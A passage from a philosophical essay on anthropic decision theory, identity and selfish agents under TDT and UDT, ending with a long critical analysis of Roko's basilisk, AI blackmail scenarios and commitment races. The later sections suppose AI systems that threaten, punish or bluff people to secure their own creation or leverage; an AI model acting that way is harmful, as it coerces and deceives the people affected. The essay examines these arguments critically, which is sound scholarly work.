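ADT also gives a less alarming account of some bets that make anthropic rules look absurd. In Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics gives no reason to prefer either. A philosopher who relies on SIA is almost certain that the universe is the larger one, and bets on it at a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence. Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger a trillion trillion. Under ADT, a philosopher who cares about all the philosophers' winnings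 accepts the same odds, because if he is right there are a trillion trillion winners. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds. If some of the philosophers are selfish and others altruistic, the two groups' decisions aren't linked, because they would act differently even if they all expected to act alike.

SSA leads to the Doomsday argument, according to which humanity will probably die out soon, because we are more likely to be among the few humans of a short history than the many of a long one. Armstrong reproduces its effect with an agent who values average wealth. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of survival, with a total population of 1,000 if it survives and 100 if it doesn't. The agent can have £1 if humanity survives, or £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. The first option raises average wealth by an expected 0.05p and the second by 0.275p, so she bets on the coin. She acts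 as if she feared extinction, even though she gives survival and heads the same probability. She prefers the coin only because £1 raises the average more in a small population.

### Is a betting price a probability?

One can object that the rate at which someone will trade one thing for another isn't a probability. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether Mary is the only person who will ever live or whether Tom will live after her. She can give up one piece of chocolate so that Tom gets some if he exists. If she cares about him as much as herself, and each piece is worth the same, she should agree when he would get more than two pieces. If she is selfish, no amount is enough. Treating her exchange rate as the probability that Tom exists would make that probability 1/2 when she is kind and 0 when she is selfish, but her kindness doesn't affect whether he exists. Her exchange rate depends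 both on how likely Tom is to exist and on how much she cares about him.

Similarly, a price of £2/3 doesn't show that Beauty's credence in tails is 2/3, and the price changing with her values doesn't show that no credence is correct. Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool for anthropic problems, but ADT establishes only the weaker claim that an agent can make these choices without anthropic probabilities. DiGiovanni, who holds that beliefs don't depend on decisions, could accept that claim and still ask how confident Beauty should be.

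Someone who moves from anthropic rules to values also needs new arguments, because the arguments for the rules don't carry over. Elga's reasons for answering 1/3 concern what Beauty learns when someone tells her the day, and they give her no reason to prefer sums to averages.

Ordinary updating can also be translated into values. This is easiest to see in simple updateless decision theory, a simplified version of UDT. It specifies the possible worlds and their prior probabilities, the situations in which the agent might have to choose, and the outcome of each policy in each world. It then applies UDT's rule.

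Suppose a predictor tosses a coin that has a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and the agent must answer "H", which saves the world, or "T", which destroys it. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have saved the world only if it expected her to answer "T" on heads. Let a saved world be worth 1 and a destroyed world 0. The next table also shows what happens if she stops caring about the tails world and gives every outcome there the same utility, *c*.

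| Utilities | Answering "H" | Answering "T" |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| *c* for every outcome on tails | 0.001 + 0.999*c* | 0.999*c* |

She answers "T" with the original utilities, but with the altered ones she answers "H", as she would if she had updated on heads. So someone who opposes paying in counterfactual mugging could adopt the updateless formula and still refuse to pay. UDT's advice in that problem depends on the agent caring about other possible worlds in the usual way.

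An updateless theorist can give two reasons for keeping the original utilities. First, if the agent discovered that she was only the hypothetical person in somebody's prediction, but that her answer would affect the real world, she would probably still care what happened there. Second, the translation doesn't work when her choice determines whether she exists. Suppose one policy gives her a life worth 0.6, and the other means that she never exists. Under the altered formula, she has to compare 0.6 with *c*, but updating doesn't determine how large *c* should be. She introduced *c* only to imitate updating, so it would be odd for it to decide such a case.

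### Who gets the money?

An agent who adds or averages people's gains doesn't need to decide which of those people is her, but a selfish agent does once there is more than one candidate, because her utility function has to specify which copies, successors or simulations count as her.

Suppose a machine is about to scan Ruth without harming her and build an exact duplicate in the next room. She must choose between $10 that she can spend before the scan, $60 for the person who climbs out of the scanner, and $100 for the duplicate. She is selfish, so she counts only money that goes to her.

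| Account of identity | $10 before the scan | $60 for the person in the scanner | $100 for the duplicate | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | 10 | 60 | 0 | $60 |
| Psychological, non-branching | 10 | 0 | 0 | $10 |
| Pattern | 10 | 60 | 100 | $100 |

The second row assumes that copying preserves psychological continuity, so neither of the later people is Ruth. In the third row, both are.

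Nobody predicts Ruth's choice, so CDT, EDT and TDT recommend the same choice under any given account. Her choice varies between accounts because they differ on what "money for me" refers to, which changes her utilities. If she counted everyone's dollars equally, she would choose the $100 under all three accounts.

### Does identity matter?

Parfit argued that even a selfish person shouldn't base such choices on identity. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of Ruth's brain into two heads. On the non-branching account, the survivor with the left half is Ruth only if the other operation fails. But that operation takes place in another room, and its result changes nothing about this survivor, including her memories and plans. Parfit concluded that Ruth should care about psychological continuity, which she has with both survivors, and that identity in itself doesn't matter.

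Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, argues that almost every account makes identity depend on outside facts to an implausible degree. On David Lewis's account, for example, two people shared Ruth's body all along, so the number of people in the room before the surgery depends on what the surgeons did later. Kowalczyk holds that nothing of moral importance can depend on outside facts in this way.

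If Ruth accepts Parfit's conclusion and thinks a duplicate is continuous with her in the way that matters, she chooses the $100 even if she holds the non-branching account. She then agrees with the pattern theorist about what to do while denying that the duplicate is her. But her utility function is no simpler to state, because it has to specify how much continuity is enough and whether the continuity must have a particular kind of cause.

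One reply is that some things people reasonably want do depend on outside facts. Ruth may want to be the only person who finishes her book and goes home to her husband, and a second survivor would prevent that. This seems right, but it shows only that having two successors is worse than having one, not that it is as bad as having none, which is how Ruth treats it when she settles for $10.

Another reply is that identity could matter to what we may do to people without affecting how good an outcome is. Kowalczyk discusses Parfit's example of a hardship that we could impose on a child, either for that child's own greater benefit in adult life or for a similar benefit to his younger brother. Even someone who thinks the two results are equally good might think it permissible to impose the hardship only for the child's own benefit. Kowalczyk rejects this position too, but grants that Parfitian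 arguments show at most that value doesn't depend on how the stages of people's lives are grouped into persons. Value could still depend on other relations between the stages, such as how equal they are in wellbeing.

TDT does not need to settle this dispute. Under TDT, the woman at Newcomb's boxes should take one box whether she wants the money for herself or for someone suitably continuous with her. A causal decision theorist who agrees with Parfit still takes both boxes.

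### Two kinds of selfishness

Armstrong finds that the coupon's price also depends on how a selfish agent thinks of herself. A coin toss creates one person on heads and two on tails. The possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and on heads each is equally likely to be the one created. They are exactly alike, and neither knows which she is.

Armstrong calls Beauty *physically selfish* if she cares only about what happens to the particular person she is. He calls her *psychologically selfish* if, on heads, she cares about whichever of Beauty and Snow White exists, because that person has the same psychology. On tails, Beauty doesn't care about Snow White under either definition.

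| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected utility | | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 1/2 − *x* |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

A physically selfish agent bets in line with SIA, and a psychologically selfish agent bets in line with SSA. So whether selfish people should bet like thirders or halfers depends on which kind of selfishness they have.

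A weakness of the physically selfish calculation is that it includes a world in which Beauty doesn't exist, even though she is awake and considering a coupon. Armstrong himself doubts that people can reason from behind a "veil of ignorance" about whether they exist.

The forum post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* disputes Armstrong's argument that selfish agents should pay only up to 1/2 because their situation matches that of agents who average utility. For agents who add or average utility, we can imagine a benevolent creator who shares their goals and chooses a policy for them before the toss. But selfish people want different things, so no creator can share the goals of all of them.

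A comment on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* instead considers gnomes, one in every cell, including the cell that is empty on heads. If the gnomes share the goals of agents who add or average, the prices are again 2/3 and 1/2. A gnome might instead care only about the occupant of its own cell. If the two cells are equally likely to be the empty one on heads, that occupant loses *x* with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − *x* with probability 1/2, so the gnome would pay up to 2/3. This matches the physically selfish Beauty's price and avoids the difficulty about existence, since the gnome exists however the coin lands. But a person who has just woken up knows that her cell isn't empty, so it is unclear why she should adopt the gnome's point of view.

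Armstrong suspects selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so. He also thinks philosophers usually reason in the wrong direction. An agent could start from what she wants and infer a useful notion of identity from that, instead of first working out who she is and then what to want.

### Can an updateless agent be selfish?

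In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks how anyone could design a selfish agent in the first place, and considers three possibilities:

1. The agent's utility depends on what it perceives. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner, works in this way.
2. The agent has a fixed utility function that covers the whole world and contains a detailed description of the agent itself.
3. The agent's utility function changes with experience. It begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

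Agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so beforehand they would want to turn themselves into agents that pay. The second kind has no such conflict, but Dai notes that humans aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

A commenter replies that a pointer could replace the description. A file position stored on a computer leads to the right data as long as it stays on that computer, and a brain might similarly refer to whoever it belongs to. This plausibly explains how a human can be selfish without a description of herself. But if someone copies the whole computer, the same file position leads to different data on each copy, and two copies of a brain would likewise care about different people.

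In the discussion, Dai gives the example of an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to pick the two units for the other copy, but afterwards the chooser wants the one unit for itself. Parfit's view doesn't remove this conflict, because the egoist is continuous with both copies beforehand and has reason to care about both, but once they have separated, neither copy is continuous with the other's future.

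TDT resolves the conflict only if both copies choose. If each has to decide whether to keep one unit or give the other copy two, they decide alike, so each gets two units by giving and one by keeping. If only one copy chooses, and knows it, she gets nothing by giving, so a selfish TDT agent who has updated on this knowledge keeps the unit. A copy who didn't yet know which of them would choose would favour a policy of giving, since an even chance of receiving two units is better than an even chance of keeping one.

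UDT can't represent the chooser's preference, because its utility function is fixed in advance and concerns whole worlds. It can still value copies unequally, for instance by counting only the copy in room 1. But if the copies can't see their room numbers, both will act for the benefit of whoever is in room 1, and a selfish person in room 2 doesn't want that. So a TDT agent who updates can have indexical preferences, while UDT rules out any preference that changes as the agent learns which copy she is.

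Dai doesn't treat this as proof that selfishness is irrational. A selfish agent who came to accept UDT could permanently fix her present values and write a description of herself into them. Or she could decide that her values should never have changed in response to observations, and restore earlier ones. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish.

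A defender of UDT can compare selfish copies to a person who always overvalues the present moment. That person does better by binding her future selves to a consistent plan, and an egoist about to be copied does better by first making both copies care about each other. But, as in counterfactual mugging, a copy already facing the choice can agree that such a commitment would have been a good idea and still prefer the one unit for herself.

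## Does accepting the theory commit one to the argument about simulated punishment?

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko published an argument that combines TDT with a forecast about artificial intelligence and a utilitarian view of value. Some later versions add simulated copies of the reader. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing it supposedly puts people in danger. LessWrong's wiki page *Roko's basilisk* quotes a 2014 *Slate* article, according to which the danger arises "if you've committed yourself to timeless decision theory". If that is right, accepting TDT is a larger and less welcome commitment than it first appears.

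### What Roko concluded, and how people received it

Roko imagined an extremely powerful AI built to promote what humanity would want on reflection. The sooner such an AI existed, the more harm it could prevent. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, so the AI would exist sooner.

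The wiki page uses two agents to explain how this threat could work without anyone delivering it. Alice lives now, and Bob will exist later. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Alice has read his program and is certain that he will exist, she knows what he will do, though he has never sent her a message. Bob can later reason that Alice worked out his behaviour before she decided, so her decision depended on how he was programmed.

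Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring Yudkowsky's research institute an angry mob rather than donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) stresses this because later articles often described the argument as an appeal for money, without citing anyone who had used it that way.

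According to Bensinger, other users promptly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky nevertheless deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, and outsiders concluded that the forum's users believed the argument. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Roko's version was correct, but had feared that some unknown variant might work.

Some commenters dispute parts of this account. One says it leaves out how many users found something along these lines plausible, as the ban itself suggests. Bensinger accepts that worry about a variant played some part in the ban, but thinks anger at Roko played a larger one. Another commenter argues that Roko's conclusion follows from premises common on LessWrong at the time: a very powerful future AI, utilitarian values, and a decision theory that one-boxes. This last claim is about the argument itself, whereas the ban is evidence only of what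 Yudkowsky feared.

### Six premises

| Premise | Subject | Does the argument survive without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build such an AI | Forecasting | No |
| The AI values its own early creation enough to harm people for it | Values | No, though its aims needn't be utilitarian |
| It has a reason to punish people after the fact | Decision theory | No |
| The hearer's choice depends on what the AI would really do | Decision theory, and the facts of the case | No |
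| The punished simulation is the hearer, or she can't tell that she isn't the simulation | Identity or anthropics | Yes, if the AI can punish her in person or she cares about the simulation anyway |
| The hearer cares what happens to whoever is punished | Values | No |

The forecast has to pick out one AI among many possible ones. A commenter on the forum post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because the stakes are infinite. We can imagine any number of beings that would punish us for not pursuing their goals, and we can't know which to obey. A reader of Bensinger's account adds that an AI that rewarded its supporters and punished nobody would attract more help than one that made threats.

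Roko called the punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later forum post, describes the reasoning as improving many lives by harming a few people. Yudkowsky replied that torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values, so an AI that used them would not promote what humanity wants. This dispute matters more for Roko's complaint about the design than for the threat, because an AI that wanted only paperclips might also have liked to exist sooner, and a TDT agent can have any of these aims.

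The argument depends on simulation only if the AI can't punish the hearer herself, for instance because she has died. On the pattern account of identity, an exact simulation would be her. On the other accounts, the threat to punish a simulation gives her a reason to worry only if she might already be the simulation or if she cares about it. A selfish person who holds the bodily account and is sure that she isn't simulated has no reason to fear this punishment, whichever decision theory she follows.

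### Whose decision theory matters?

If a hearer who follows CDT is convinced that an AI will punish her for not helping, she has an ordinary causal reason to help, since her refusal would cause the later punishment. The *Slate* article suggests that she endangers herself by accepting TDT, but it is the AI's decision theory, not hers, that makes a difference.

If the AI follows CDT, it has no reason to punish anyone. By the time it exists, the hearer has made her choice, and punishing her would use up resources without changing the past. TDT weakens this objection, because a TDT agent also considers what depends on its policy without being caused by it. Suppose the hearer's help is worth *G* to the AI, punishing her would cost it *k*, and she helps with probability *p* if the AI is one that punishes. Let *d* be the amount by which its being such an AI raises the probability that she helps.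 Compared with never punishing, the policy of punishing is worth

*dG* − (1 − *p*)*k*

If *d* is zero, punishing has a downside but no benefit, so an AI that follows TDT has no more reason to punish than one that follows CDT.

*d* is above zero only if the hearer's choice depends on what the AI would really do. Someone frightened by Roko's argument may change her behaviour, but she would have read the same argument and felt the same fear if the AI were going to punish nobody. Alice is in a different position because she has read Bob's program. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, had the knowledge needed to get into Alice's position, even by trying. FDT can't supply the missing dependence, since Yudkowsky and Soares require the graph of what depends on what as an input.

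A threat could make the AI less likely to exist, so *d* could be negative. Roko's own response to the imagined threat was to oppose building the AI, and Bensinger points out that people have reason to punish attempts at blackmail. A very large *G* could make even a tiny positive *d* sufficient. But if we can't tell whether *d* is positive or negative, a larger *G* increases both the possible gain and the possible loss, without giving the AI a reason to punish.

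Even if an AI's threat worked, the best outcome for the AI would be for people to believe the threat without the AI making the effort to carry it out. A commenter objects that an AI that reasoned this way would two-box in Newcomb's problem, whereas the argument assumes an AI that one-boxes. Bensinger answers that the usual description of Newcomb's problem rules out fooling the predictor, but nothing guarantees that a human could see through a superintelligent AI's bluff. This seems right, because a TDT agent one-boxes on the grounds that the prediction depends on what it decides, and it has no similar reason to carry out a threat if the victim can't tell a real threat from a bluff.

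TDT therefore bears on only two of the six premises, the AI's reason to punish and the dependence that this reason requires. Under TDT, an AI could have such a reason, but the theory doesn't imply that any AI will have one or show that anyone's choice depends on a future AI's policy.

### A version without threats

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to make the argument without the threat. The post describes someone wondering whether to do all she can to create observers who will face the same question and suffer horribly if they answer no. If enough people have answered yes, the universe may be full of simulated observers considering this question, and she may be one of them.

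The post supports this with SSA. In the world as it appears, perhaps one person in ten thousand ever considers the question, while in a world full of such simulations nearly every observer does. The fact that she is considering it therefore favours the simulated world by 10,000 to 1. If she had given that world a probability of one in a million, she should now give it about 1%.

The size of the update depends entirely on the anthropic rule. Under the narrowest form of SSA, there is no update, because somebody considers the question in either world. Under SIA, if 700,000 people (one in ten thousand of seven billion) consider the question in the world as it appears, the odds of a world with seven trillion simulated observers would rise by a factor of ten million. The post's author later wonders whether any update is justified, since in either world exactly one observer is the person asking.

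This version is a problem for causal theorists too. If a selfish causal theorist thinks she may be simulated, answering yes could spare her the punishment. TDT may weaken the argument, because the simulations exist only if other people answered yes. If those people reasoned as a follower of TDT does, her answering no means that they also answered no and created no simulations. If they reasoned differently, their answers don't depend on hers, and she has to weigh her credence that she is simulated against what she would give up by complying, as a causal theorist would.

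### Refusing threats as a policy

Even someone who could predict the AI as well as Alice predicts Bob would have a reply to the argument, because a threat is worth making only to someone who might give in. Soares and Fallenstein describe two cases of blackmail in which the decision theories respond differently to threats. In both, a researcher can predict whether an AI that trades on the stock market would give in to a demand for $100 million.

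In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher has written a virus that, once released, will crash the market unless the AI pays within a day. A crash would cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each, so the researcher is cautious and releases the virus only if the AI would pay. In Evidential Blackmail, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the AI $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends a demand for payment only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI wouldn't. In the demand, the researcher explains all this without revealing which case has occurred.

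| | Expected loss if it always pays | Expected loss if it always refuses | CDT, once the demand arrives | EDT, once the demand arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $0 | Pays | Pays |
| Evidential Blackmail | $100.2 million | $0.6 million | Refuses | Pays |

Under CDT, the AI pays once the virus is out because paying costs less than the crash. In Evidential Blackmail, EDT recommends paying because, given the demand, paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Under FDT, the AI refuses in both cases because what its function would return affects whether the demand arrives, but not whether there is a scandal.

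The researcher doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail misjudges payers and refusers with the same probability *e*, the expected loss is $100(1 − *e*) million for an AI that would pay and $150*e* million for one that would refuse. Refusing is the better policy if *e* is below 40%.

Yudkowsky likewise argued in his 2010 reply to Roko that an agent should accept deals that benefit both sides and ignore blackmail. But according to the wiki page, nobody has proved that TDT or UDT resists blackmail in general, or that either gives in to it, and if they did give in, that would suggest neither is the best theory. That may be so, but showing that TDT isn't the best theory wouldn't protect anyone who had already accepted it.

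Like a follower of TDT, a causal theorist has good reason to commit to refusing blackmail if she can bind herself before the blackmailer makes a prediction. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes that FDT belongs to a separate subject, which the post calls "commitment theory", and so isn't a rival to CDT and EDT. On that view, a causal theorist could agree that refusing is the best commitment and still give in if she had never made it.

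### Who commits first?

The blackmailer can also make commitments. One commenter on Bensinger's account objects that Alice has no incentive to commit to ignoring Bob's threats if Bob has already committed to ignoring her commitment. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) treats this as a general difficulty. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash, but if both do it at once, they crash.

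Who moves "first" here depends on how much each side has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent who works out somebody else's commitment and adapts to it has in effect moved second, even if the other party doesn't exist yet. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that agents have a motive to do it before they have thought carefully. He imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

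Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races, which the wiki page quotes, doesn't require committing first. Suppose two people can share $10 only if they agree on a division, and Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding $6, however early they committed to it. The drawback is that both get nothing about one time in six when this demand is made. The method also needs a standard of fairness, which is what Kokotajlo's two AIs disagree about, though a moderate disagreement would prevent only some of their agreements.

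Commitment races are a serious problem for AIs that can read each other's programs, but they do little to support Roko's argument. A person today can't find out what a future AI has committed to, so the AI gains no influence over her by committing early. The AI, if it ever exists, may be able to find out how people responded to the idea of being threatened, in which case the people moved first in Kokotajlo's sense. The commenter also objects that humans can't reliably bind themselves in advance, but they don't need to here, because the AI has nothing to gain from punishing people whose choices never depended on its policy.
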